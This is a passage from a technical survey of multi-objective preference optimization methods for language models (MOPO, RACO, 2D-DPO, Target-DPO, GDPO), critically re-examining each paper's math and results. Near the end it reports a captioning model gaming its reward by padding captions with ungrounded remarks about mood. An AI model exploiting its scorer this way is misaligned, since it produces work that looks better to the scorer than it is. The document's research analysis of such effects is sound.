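$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}(p) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}(q_k) \ge b_k \;\text{ for each secondary dimension } k$$

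Here p is the probability that a response beats a comparison response on the primary dimension, q_k is the same probability on secondary dimension k, and b_k is its floor. The parameter τ plays the same role as β in DPO. The solution has a familiar form:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

This is again a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weights λ_k. A dimension's weight rises when the dimension is below its floor and falls toward zero when it is comfortably above.

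Suppose the reference model gives three responses to a prompt equally often, and τ is 0.1. The primary dimension is helpfulness and the secondary one is safety:

| Response | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate | Share without a floor | Share with a safety floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 88% | 41% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12% | 49% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1% | 11% |

Without the floor, average safety is 0.34. Raising it to the floor of 0.5 takes a weight of about 0.73 on safety, which lowers average helpfulness from 0.77 to 0.65 and makes the balanced response B the most common. The developer chose only the floor, and the weight needed to meet it depends on the set of responses.

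Estimates from limited data can make a dimension look safer than it is, so Agnihotri and colleagues apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate of each q_k. The algorithm then trains the language model to imitate responses in the dataset, giving more weight to those the solution favours.

Developers seldom know what floors are achievable, so MOPO resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved, and updates the reference model at the same time. This prevents a sudden collapse but still allows a gradual decline. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model fell to the floor each time, five resets would allow a secondary dimension to drop to 59% of its starting level. A developer with a firm safety requirement would need to hold the floor constant. In tests with fixed limits on response length, the average length always stayed within the required range,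 though individual responses could still have fallen outside it.

The main experiments used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. The results below list helpfulness first:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| DPO on non-conflicting pairs | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
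| PARM | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| MOPO | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Rewards-in-Context and PARM both let users set the trade-off when the model generates text. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.01 and 0.05, so MOPO's lead on Zephyr is clear. On Mistral, PARM did slightly better.

In a test of three dimensions on Zephyr, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, respectively. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on helpfulness, but −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness.

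### Correcting the gradient

Another remedy keeps the weight vector but changes the training step. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts conflict-averse gradient descent. The algorithm starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and searches nearby for the step that most improves whichever dimension would do worst. The step must lie within a constant c times the length of g₀ from g₀.

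With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two-parameter example from the start of this section had a step that improved truthfulness by 0.28 and worsened brevity by 0.08. With c at 0.8, the correction gives:

| Step | Change in truthfulness | Change in brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| Corrected | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Corrected with clipping | +0.33 | +0.06 |

The plain correction lets brevity improve too, but both dimensions now improve equally, even though the developer prefers truthfulness. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, fixes this with clipping. The correction is a mixture of the two gradients, in this case with weights of 0.36 for truthfulness and 0.64 for brevity. RACO caps each weight at the one the developer chose, which reduces brevity's to 0.4. Both dimensions still improve, but truthfulness improves more.

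Clipping doesn't always change the step. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it has no effect because the whole correction goes to brevity and the algorithm rescales the correction to a fixed length after clipping. The distance c matters more in that case. When c is 0.4, brevity still gets worse, but by 0.06 instead of 0.26. When c is 0.8, both dimensions improve by about 0.14.

The researchers prove that RACO converges to a point where no small step can reduce the weighted loss. Plain training on the weighted loss has the same target, so the correction changes only the path training takes and perhaps which of several such points the model reaches. The correction also can't help with a pair whose two gradients are exactly opposite.

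One test used about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. People labelled the summaries for quality, and the conciseness labels were based on length. The two labels conflicted in 60% of pairs. On both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had a better Pareto front than a weighted sum of DPO losses and AMoPO, a more recent method. When quality had 80% of the weight, all three methods improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness. These scores measure how well a model separates held-out pairs, not the summaries it writes. In a second test, two judge models scored generated summaries for quality and faithfulness, and RACO again had the better front.

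GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers on BeaverTails with those of the two baselines, across four models, and was instructed to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight in training, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%, and with 20% on helpfulness, its win rate was as low as 43% in one case. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 166 judgments, which is too few to distinguish a 55% win rate from chance.

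The researchers chose different values of c for different models, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama chat models to 0.8 for base models. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where the uncorrected step is most likely to harm the lower-weighted dimension.

### What each remedy needs

All four remedies avoid training a separate reward model, which MODPO needs for every dimension but one. Their other requirements differ:

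| Remedy | What the developer sets | Training | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO | Weights, when generating text | One DPO model per dimension, then another round for each | Yes, with rewriting and filtering |
| SPO | An order, and a penalty for losses on earlier dimensions | One round per dimension | No |
| MOPO | A primary dimension, and floors for the rest | One run per set of floors | No |
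| RACO | A weight vector and the distance c | One run per weight vector, with a gradient for each dimension at every step | No |

Of these methods, only SIPO can add responses that are good on both dimensions when the data lacks them, but the model must be able to write such responses. SPO suits a developer who receives data for a new dimension after training the model on others. MOPO suits a requirement expressed as a minimum. RACO needs the fewest changes to training with weighted losses, but it has the least to correct when gradients are nearly perpendicular, as Bhandari and colleagues found.

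The papers' main comparisons don't test any of these methods against the other three, so there is no good basis for ranking them. A test of all four should also include a simpler option, ordinary DPO on only the non-conflicting pairs, which beat MODPO on all three dimensions in MOPO's three-dimension experiment.

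## Limiting the signal to the relevant part of a response

A rejected answer may contain one false sentence among several true ones, and standard DPO lowers the probability of all of them. A developer who knows which sentence is false can limit the training signal to that sentence.

The idea goes back to fine-grained RLHF. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people label separate segments of each response and used the labels as rewards in reinforcement learning. Later methods applied the idea to DPO.

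### Token masks and token weights

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of a response, which are words or parts of words. A developer can give each term in it a weight u_t:

$$\hat r_u(x,y) = \beta \sum_t u_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is the tokens before it. Standard DPO sets every weight to 1. A token mask uses 1 for the tokens that should count and 0 for the rest, while graded weights also allow values between 0 and 1 or above 1.

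Suppose that this is the rejected answer to a question about Mount Everest:

> Everest is the highest mountain above sea level. It stands on the border between Nepal and China. Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary first reached the summit in 1963. Most people who climb it do so in May.

Only the third sentence is false (the year was 1953). After some training, the sums of the log-ratios for the four sentences might be:

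| Sentence | Log-ratio | DPO | Mask | Graded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 (true) | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 (false) | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (true) | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.74 |

With DPO, 1.4 of the total drop of 2.0 comes from true sentences, and that part lowers the loss just as much as an equal drop in the false sentence would. With the mask, making the true sentences less likely no longer lowers the loss. Their probabilities can still change indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence. Minimal rewrites achieve a similar effect by changing the data, but a mask also works when the two answers are unrelated.

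### Scoring every sentence on several dimensions

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) combined token weights with separate dimensions. They split the responses in HelpSteer2 into sentences and had GPT-4o score each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each dimension. They call the resulting dataset HelpSteer-2D.

The scores show that ordinary DPO penalizes a lot of correct text. In rejected responses, 65.8% of sentences received full marks for correctness, compared with 78.8% in chosen responses. Every sentence received full marks in nearly a third of rejected responses, while over half of chosen responses had at least one sentence that did not.

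For training, a weight vector combines each sentence's five scores into a total, s. The researchers used weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others. If the shorter response has N sentences, the method takes the N highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the N lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one, and matches them in order. The loss for the pair of responses is then

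$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_{w,k}\, h_{w,k} - \beta\, s_{l,k}\, h_{l,k}\big)$$

where h is the sum of the log-ratios over a sentence's tokens, and w and l mark the chosen and rejected responses.

Li and colleagues justify the weights by treating them as a different β for each token. For the optimal model π*, they derive

$$\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

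Here r_t is the reward for token t and V_t is the value the model can expect from that point on. Summing over a response cancels every V term except the first, V_0. V_0 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, as Z(x) does in DPO.

The derivation gives the method only limited support. It requires β_t to be fixed before the model picks the token, but a sentence's score depends on how the sentence ends. A larger β also keeps the optimal model closer to the reference model, so at the optimum a heavily weighted sentence would change less, not more. The weights presumably help because a larger weight produces a larger gradient during training, which stops well short of the optimum.

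The paper says training should push hardest against the worst sentences of the rejected response, but the code in its appendix gives the best sentences the most weight. For both responses, it sets each sentence's weight to 1 plus a quarter of its score, and then rescales the weights. Suppose the first sentence about Everest, which is true, has a total score of 3.7 and the false one has 1.3. Their weights before rescaling are 1.93 and 1.33, so at the first step training pushes about 45% harder against each token of the true sentence than against each token of the false one. If the chosen response has at least four sentences, the method keeps all four sentences of the rejected response, so the selection step doesn't correct this. Selection helps only when the rejected response is longer, because the method then leaves out its best sentences.

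### Locating the signal or choosing the dimension

Li and colleagues compared DPO with two versions of their method on the same prompts and responses. 1D-DPO scores sentences for helpfulness only, while 2D-DPO scores them on all five dimensions. AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 25.1 | 30.7 | 7.31 |
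| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 |
| 1D-DPO | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 |
| 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no extra training | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.25 |
| DPO | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| 1D-DPO | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
| 2D-DPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

Averaged over the two models, scoring sentences adds 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval, and the four extra dimensions add another 0.4 on each. If these averages are taken at face value, locating the signal accounts for somewhat more of the gain on these two tests than adding dimensions does. On MT-Bench, each step adds about 0.1.

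These differences are too small to support that conclusion. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way. Changing β affects the score more than changing the method does. 2D-DPO on Qwen scores 30.3 with β at 0.2, but 29.2 at 0.1 and 27.4 at 0.5. The researchers ran the other methods at 0.2, which was the best of the five values they tried for their own method.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of the added dimensions. Going from DPO to 1D-DPO changes the scores, which now come from GPT-4o, and the loss, as well as adding location. A run that scored whole responses on all five dimensions would show what the dimensions add without location, but there isn't one. The comparison also doesn't test the choice of a single dimension, because 2D-DPO adds four dimensions to helpfulness. Testing that choice would require comparing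 sentence-level training on correctness alone with sentence-level training on helpfulness alone. Correctness had the largest weight in 2D-DPO, but the methods barely differed on it when the judge scored the trained models' answers. The paper suggests that Qwen's earlier training had already covered correctness.

The clearest gain was for a Llama-3-8B model trained only with supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Its Arena-Hard win rate was 3.7% with DPO and 6.9% with 2D-DPO, a difference well outside the confidence intervals. The researchers didn't report 1D-DPO for this model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from scoring individual sentences and how much from scoring separate dimensions.

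### Penalizing only the faulty lines of a program

Errors in code are easier to locate because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Target-DPO. GPT-4o wrote a program and some tests for it, then revised the program until it passed, up to five times. The passing version became the chosen response, and a randomly selected earlier version became the rejected one.

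To find the error, the method identifies the longest common subsequence of the two versions, which is the longest series of lines that appears in both in the same order. Any line of the rejected program outside that series counts as faulty. The researchers discarded pairs whose differences were cosmetic and pairs in which the faulty part was only comments or ran to more than 20 lines, leaving 59,000 pairs.

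The mask applies only to the rejected program. Training lowers the probability of its faulty lines, ignores its other lines, and raises the probability of the whole chosen program. Each result below is the average of nine scores from four families of coding tests. Code-Optimise, an earlier method, samples many programs and pairs them by their test results.

| Model | No extra training | DPO on the same pairs | Code-Optimise | Target-DPO |
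|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | not reported | 30.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 48.9 | 55.3 |

Target-DPO beats DPO by 3.3 to 14.2 points, a much larger margin than 2D-DPO's. But DPO is a weak baseline here, since it improved none of the three models with a reported starting score. Wu and colleagues think DPO does poorly because the text that the two programs share makes it hard for the model to tell what matters.

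Much of Target-DPO's gain could also come from imitating correct programs, which doesn't require locating the error. In DPO's gradient, the terms for a shared opening cancel, as they do in CLAIR's revised pairs. Target-DPO removes these terms from the rejected side only, so they no longer cancel and the model learns to imitate the whole correct program.

The ablations make it possible to check this. They use RPO, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen program to the DPO loss. Here are averages over four scores from the HumanEval and MBPP tests, recomputed from the individual results, so a few differ slightly from the paper's:

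| What training penalizes in the rejected program | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (RPO) | 75.4 | 63.1 |
| Everything in half the pairs, faulty lines in the rest | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Faulty lines and one or two lines around them | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| Nothing (fine-tuning on correct programs) | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Faulty lines only | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| No training | 77.7 | 63.6 |

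For Qwen, fine-tuning without a penalty produces nearly all of the improvement over the starting model. On a broader set of seven scores, fine-tuning raises Qwen from 52.1 to 63.2, and the masked penalty adds only 2.1. The mask still matters, because every looser penalty in the table did worse than no penalty. Even one or two extra lines of context turned a small benefit into a small loss. The mask's advantage over fine-tuning is larger on harder problems. On BigCodeBench, which asks for programs that call many different libraries, Qwen averages 36.8 with the mask and 31.8 with fine-tuning.

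Wu and colleagues also tried masking both programs, so that the model trained only on the lines that differed. This was the strictest way to limit the signal, but the model lost its basic ability to write code, and they could not benchmark it properly.

### Letting a second model pick the tokens

Both of these methods need something to point out the error, either a judge model or a corrected version. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, does without either by comparing the model in training with a reference model that has already had preference training. Each token gets the score

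$$\text{chosen: } \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Selective-DPO applies the DPO loss only to the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. If the reference model gives a token in the chosen response a probability of 0.6 and the model being trained gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or 1.1. If both give it 0.9, the score is 0 and the loss probably excludes it. DPO's usual reference model would give every token a score of 0 at the first step, so Selective-DPO needs a different reference model.

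Dong tested this on two unnamed models with 80,000 preference pairs:

| Training | Reference or teacher | 0.5B model, Arena-Hard | 3B model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Selective-DPO | Same size | 14.5 | 17.9 |
| Distill-DPO | Much larger (10B or 33B) | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Selective-DPO | Much larger (10B or 33B) | 22.5 | 26.9 |

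With a reference model of the same size, selecting tokens adds 1.1 and 1.3 points over DPO. The gains in the last row are much larger, but most of them come from the larger reference model, since Distill-DPO, which trains a small model to copy a larger one's preferences, achieves most of the same improvement. With the larger reference, selecting tokens scores 2.2 points higher than Distill-DPO for both models.

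The choice of 40% matters. On the smaller model with the large reference, keeping 20% of tokens gives 18.7 and keeping 80% gives 19.3, both below Distill-DPO. The paper doesn't test a random 40% of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that these particular tokens were the right ones to keep. The paper also reports a decline on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, but gives no figure.

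For targeted training, the more basic limitation is that the selection rule doesn't specify a preference dimension. It selects tokens to which two models assign different probabilities, whether the difference involves facts, tone or punctuation. If both models assign the same probability to 1963 as the year Everest was first climbed, that false date scores 0.

### When a quality has no location

Some qualities, such as tone and organization, belong to the response as a whole. An answer can be condescending even if no single sentence is, and a badly organized answer may consist of good sentences in the wrong order. A judge forced to mark specific words for tone would probably choose its most visible signs, such as exclamation marks, and training would then remove those signs. Ordinary DPO on whole responses suits these qualities better.

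HelpSteer-2D scores completeness sentence by sentence, even though it is a quality of the whole response. For each sentence, GPT-4o scored the completeness of the response up to and including that sentence, and the score could never fall. One example in the prompt gives a sentence 1 out of 4 because the answer has only just begun, even though the accompanying comment calls the sentence a comprehensive definition. This does little harm in 2D-DPO, where completeness has a weight of 0.1. But if a developer targeted completeness alone, the sentence weights would largely depend on position, with late sentences counting more than early ones.

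Masking the errors in a rejected response can also miss omissions. For example, a program might fail because it never checks for an empty list, and the corrected version might just add two lines. Every line of the rejected program also appears in the corrected one, so the mask is empty and there is nothing to penalize. Target-DPO can still teach the missing check because it trains on the whole chosen program, but a method that used only the masked errors in rejected responses could not.

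When the quality is located in a specific part of a response, the labels must mark the right part. Li and colleagues had five people review GPT-4o's scores on 500 samples, and the majority accepted 94.9% of the scores for correctness, 87.3% for helpfulness and 99.4% for safety. People who review an existing score may accept one they would not have given themselves. GPT-4o also rated about 99% of all sentences safe, so a judge that called everything safe would do about as well on safety.

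Even a fairly accurate judge can direct much of the training penalty at true sentences, because most sentences are true. In HelpSteer-2D, about 15% of sentences in rejected responses scored 0 or 1 for correctness. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 sentences are false, and that a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 135 false sentences and 85 true ones, so 39% of the sentences that training penalizes are true. Without a mask, the share would be 85%, so the mask is still a clear improvement. But the remaining mistakes may not be random. If the judge tends to flag claims that are true but unfamiliar, training will teach the model to avoid them.

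## Weighting separate rewards in reinforcement learning

DPO usually trains on pairs of responses that someone collected and labelled beforehand, so the pairs stay the same while the model changes. If the model stops making the errors in those pairs but starts padding its answers, the pairs contain no correction for the padding. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new responses that the model writes at every step, so each update reflects the model's current behaviour. However, as in RLHF, training can push the model toward answers that the scorer overrates.

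In RLHF, PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. The model writes G responses to the same prompt, and each one gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single batch can change the model. When there are several dimensions, developers usually multiply each reward by its weight, add the results, and compute the advantage from the total.

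### Different totals, same advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalizing them can produce the same advantages from different totals. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. A response that earns both points therefore gets no more credit than one that earns a single point.

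Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

A reward on which all the responses tie contributes 0. The better response in each case then gets:

| Totals | Rewards on which the responses differ | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | One | 0.71 | 0.71 |
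| 0 and 2 | Both, in the same direction | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | Both, in opposite directions | 0 | 0 |

Finally, GDPO divides all the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. This doesn't change the two-to-one ratio. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

GRPO's normalization can erase differences between weights, as it does with differences between totals. With two responses, it keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes. If one response is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of 0.71 whether correctness and formatting are weighted 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4. GDPO gives it 0.57 with the first weights and 0.14 with the second.

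Liu and colleagues overstate the benefit of GDPO in one example. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of 0. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it also gives 0, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

### Scale acts as a weight

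With larger groups, GRPO does reflect some differences in size. Another problem is that a reward's influence on the total depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group. If the standard deviation is 2 for correctness and 0.4 for format, equal weights give correctness five times as much influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives this as the reason to normalize rewards separately.

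*Two is better than one* (2026) tested whether to normalize rewards separately before summing them or to sum them first, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The runs used the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds, and their advantages had about the same overall size. Accuracy stayed near its peak with separate normalization, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were summed first.

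Separate normalization can also give a reward too much influence. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 0 and 1 for truthfulness, and 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 for brevity. The two sets of scores are identical after normalization, so a brevity gap of 0.01, which may be noise from the judge model, counts as much as the difference between true and false. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a small constant in the denominator to stabilize rewards that barely vary, but this works only if the constant is large compared with the noise.

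GDPO doesn't correct for correlated rewards either. If two rewards measure nearly the same thing, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, that quality counts almost twice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalization that accounts for correlation, but adding it to GDPO's final step multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between dimensions.

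### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and fill in its parameters. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. These are percentages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs:

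| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no extra training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The third row shows the result of a simpler remedy, removing the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then produce larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1, but the model never learned the format. This failure may be specific to the task. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group*, removing the division made little difference on a test of survey opinions.

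The difference in scale between the two rewards could explain much of GDPO's lead here, because the range of the correctness reward was six times that of the format reward. GRPO with both rewards on the same scale would have been a useful baseline.

The mathematics experiment doesn't have this problem, since both of its rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. On AIME 2024, the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of responses over the limit were:

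| Model | No extra training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

Both methods shortened answers and reduced accuracy somewhat on these problems, but GDPO reduced it less. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in 10, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds better for length than for accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps and its correctness reward began to fall.

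For code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of tests passed, and another was for a program that passed every test within the length limit. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Averaging the four test sets gives these percentages:

| Rewards and method | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
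| Two rewards, GRPO | 60.9 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Three rewards, GRPO | 61.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

With two rewards, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was that it passed more tests. With three, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO but did better on the other two measures. Adding the third reward to GDPO reduced errors by nearly 7 points but lowered the pass rate by 1.4 points.

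### Rewards that differ in difficulty

Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. In the mathematics runs on the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. To address this, Liu and colleagues tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. With either method, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

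Suppose, for example, that 8 of 16 responses are correct and that only one response, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. GDPO gives that response +0.97 for correctness but −3.75 for length. The length score is so low because every other response earned the length reward. The response's total is positive only if the length weight is below about 0.26, compared with about 0.53 for GRPO. Above each method's threshold, training discourages the long correct answer. If every response is within the limit, the length reward has no effect at any weight.

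Changing the reward worked better. In the conditioned version, a response earns the length reward only if it is also correct. With GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit. Under the conditioned reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the limit for both methods, as a developer would expect.

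### Continuous rewards for image captions

Many preference dimensions need graded scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies c-GDPO, which is GDPO with continuous rewards, to image captions. A judge model breaks each caption into short claims. The precision reward is the share of claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The recall reward is the share of claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The third reward averages the judge's scores for clarity, fluency and coherence. All three rewards range from 0 to 1.

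They prove that, given the same competing responses, GRPO assigns the same advantage to any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum. Suppose that two competing captions score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two equally weighted dimensions. A third caption could be balanced or lopsided:

| Third caption | GRPO advantage | c-GDPO advantage, before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.58 | −0.05 |
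| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.58 | +0.01 |

The proof alone is a weak argument against GRPO, because if the developer wants the highest weighted sum, two captions with equal sums should get equal advantages. The more serious problem in this example is that GRPO turns a small difference into a large advantage. The three totals are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.00, and GRPO divides the differences between them by their tiny standard deviation. This tends to happen when dimensions conflict, because high scores on one offset low scores on the other and the totals end up close together.

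In the ablations, Ye and colleagues weighted the rewards equally when training QwenVL2.5-3B, a small model that accepts images. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, CaptionQA measures how well the caption supports answers to questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
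| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three rewards, c-GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| All three rewards, GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. That gap is too large to dismiss as test noise, but a second run would help, since reinforcement learning sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the method. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence, because the paper lists what appears to be the same full configuration at −12.0 on CapArena in one table and −19.0 in another.

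The researchers also varied the weight on precision, keeping the other two weights at 0.3. Including the precision reward mattered far more than its exact weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, while weights from 0.2 to 0.4 all gave scores between 52.0 and 52.8.

These experiments also show how a model can exploit its scorer. When the researchers dropped the requirement that claims refer to something one could point to, the model filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition. Its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks referred to their "raw and natural beauty". DCScore fell to 39.2 and CapArena to −85.7.

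### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight may suit the start of training but not the end. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs* uses a schedule that gradually raises the influence of its knowledge-graph reward during training. Diagnostic Adaptive Policy Optimization (DiAPO), from *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead sets the weights according to the model's scores.

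AnthroDial trains models to chat like a person with a given background. A judge scores every message on dimensions such as naturalness, and the whole conversation on others such as consistency. DiAPO keeps a running estimate θ of the model's performance on each dimension, between 0 and 1, and calculates the weight as

$$w_k \;\propto\; \alpha_k\,\big(\epsilon + (1-\theta_k)^p\big)\,\omega_k$$

Here α_k is the importance the developers assigned to the dimension. The middle factor is larger for weaker dimensions, and the small constant ε keeps mastered ones from losing all their weight. The factor ω_k is highest when the model's average score on the current task is slightly below θ_k, and falls when the task looks much too easy or too hard. All responses in a group share the same weights, so the comparison between them is fair. The final reward mixes in the original weights:

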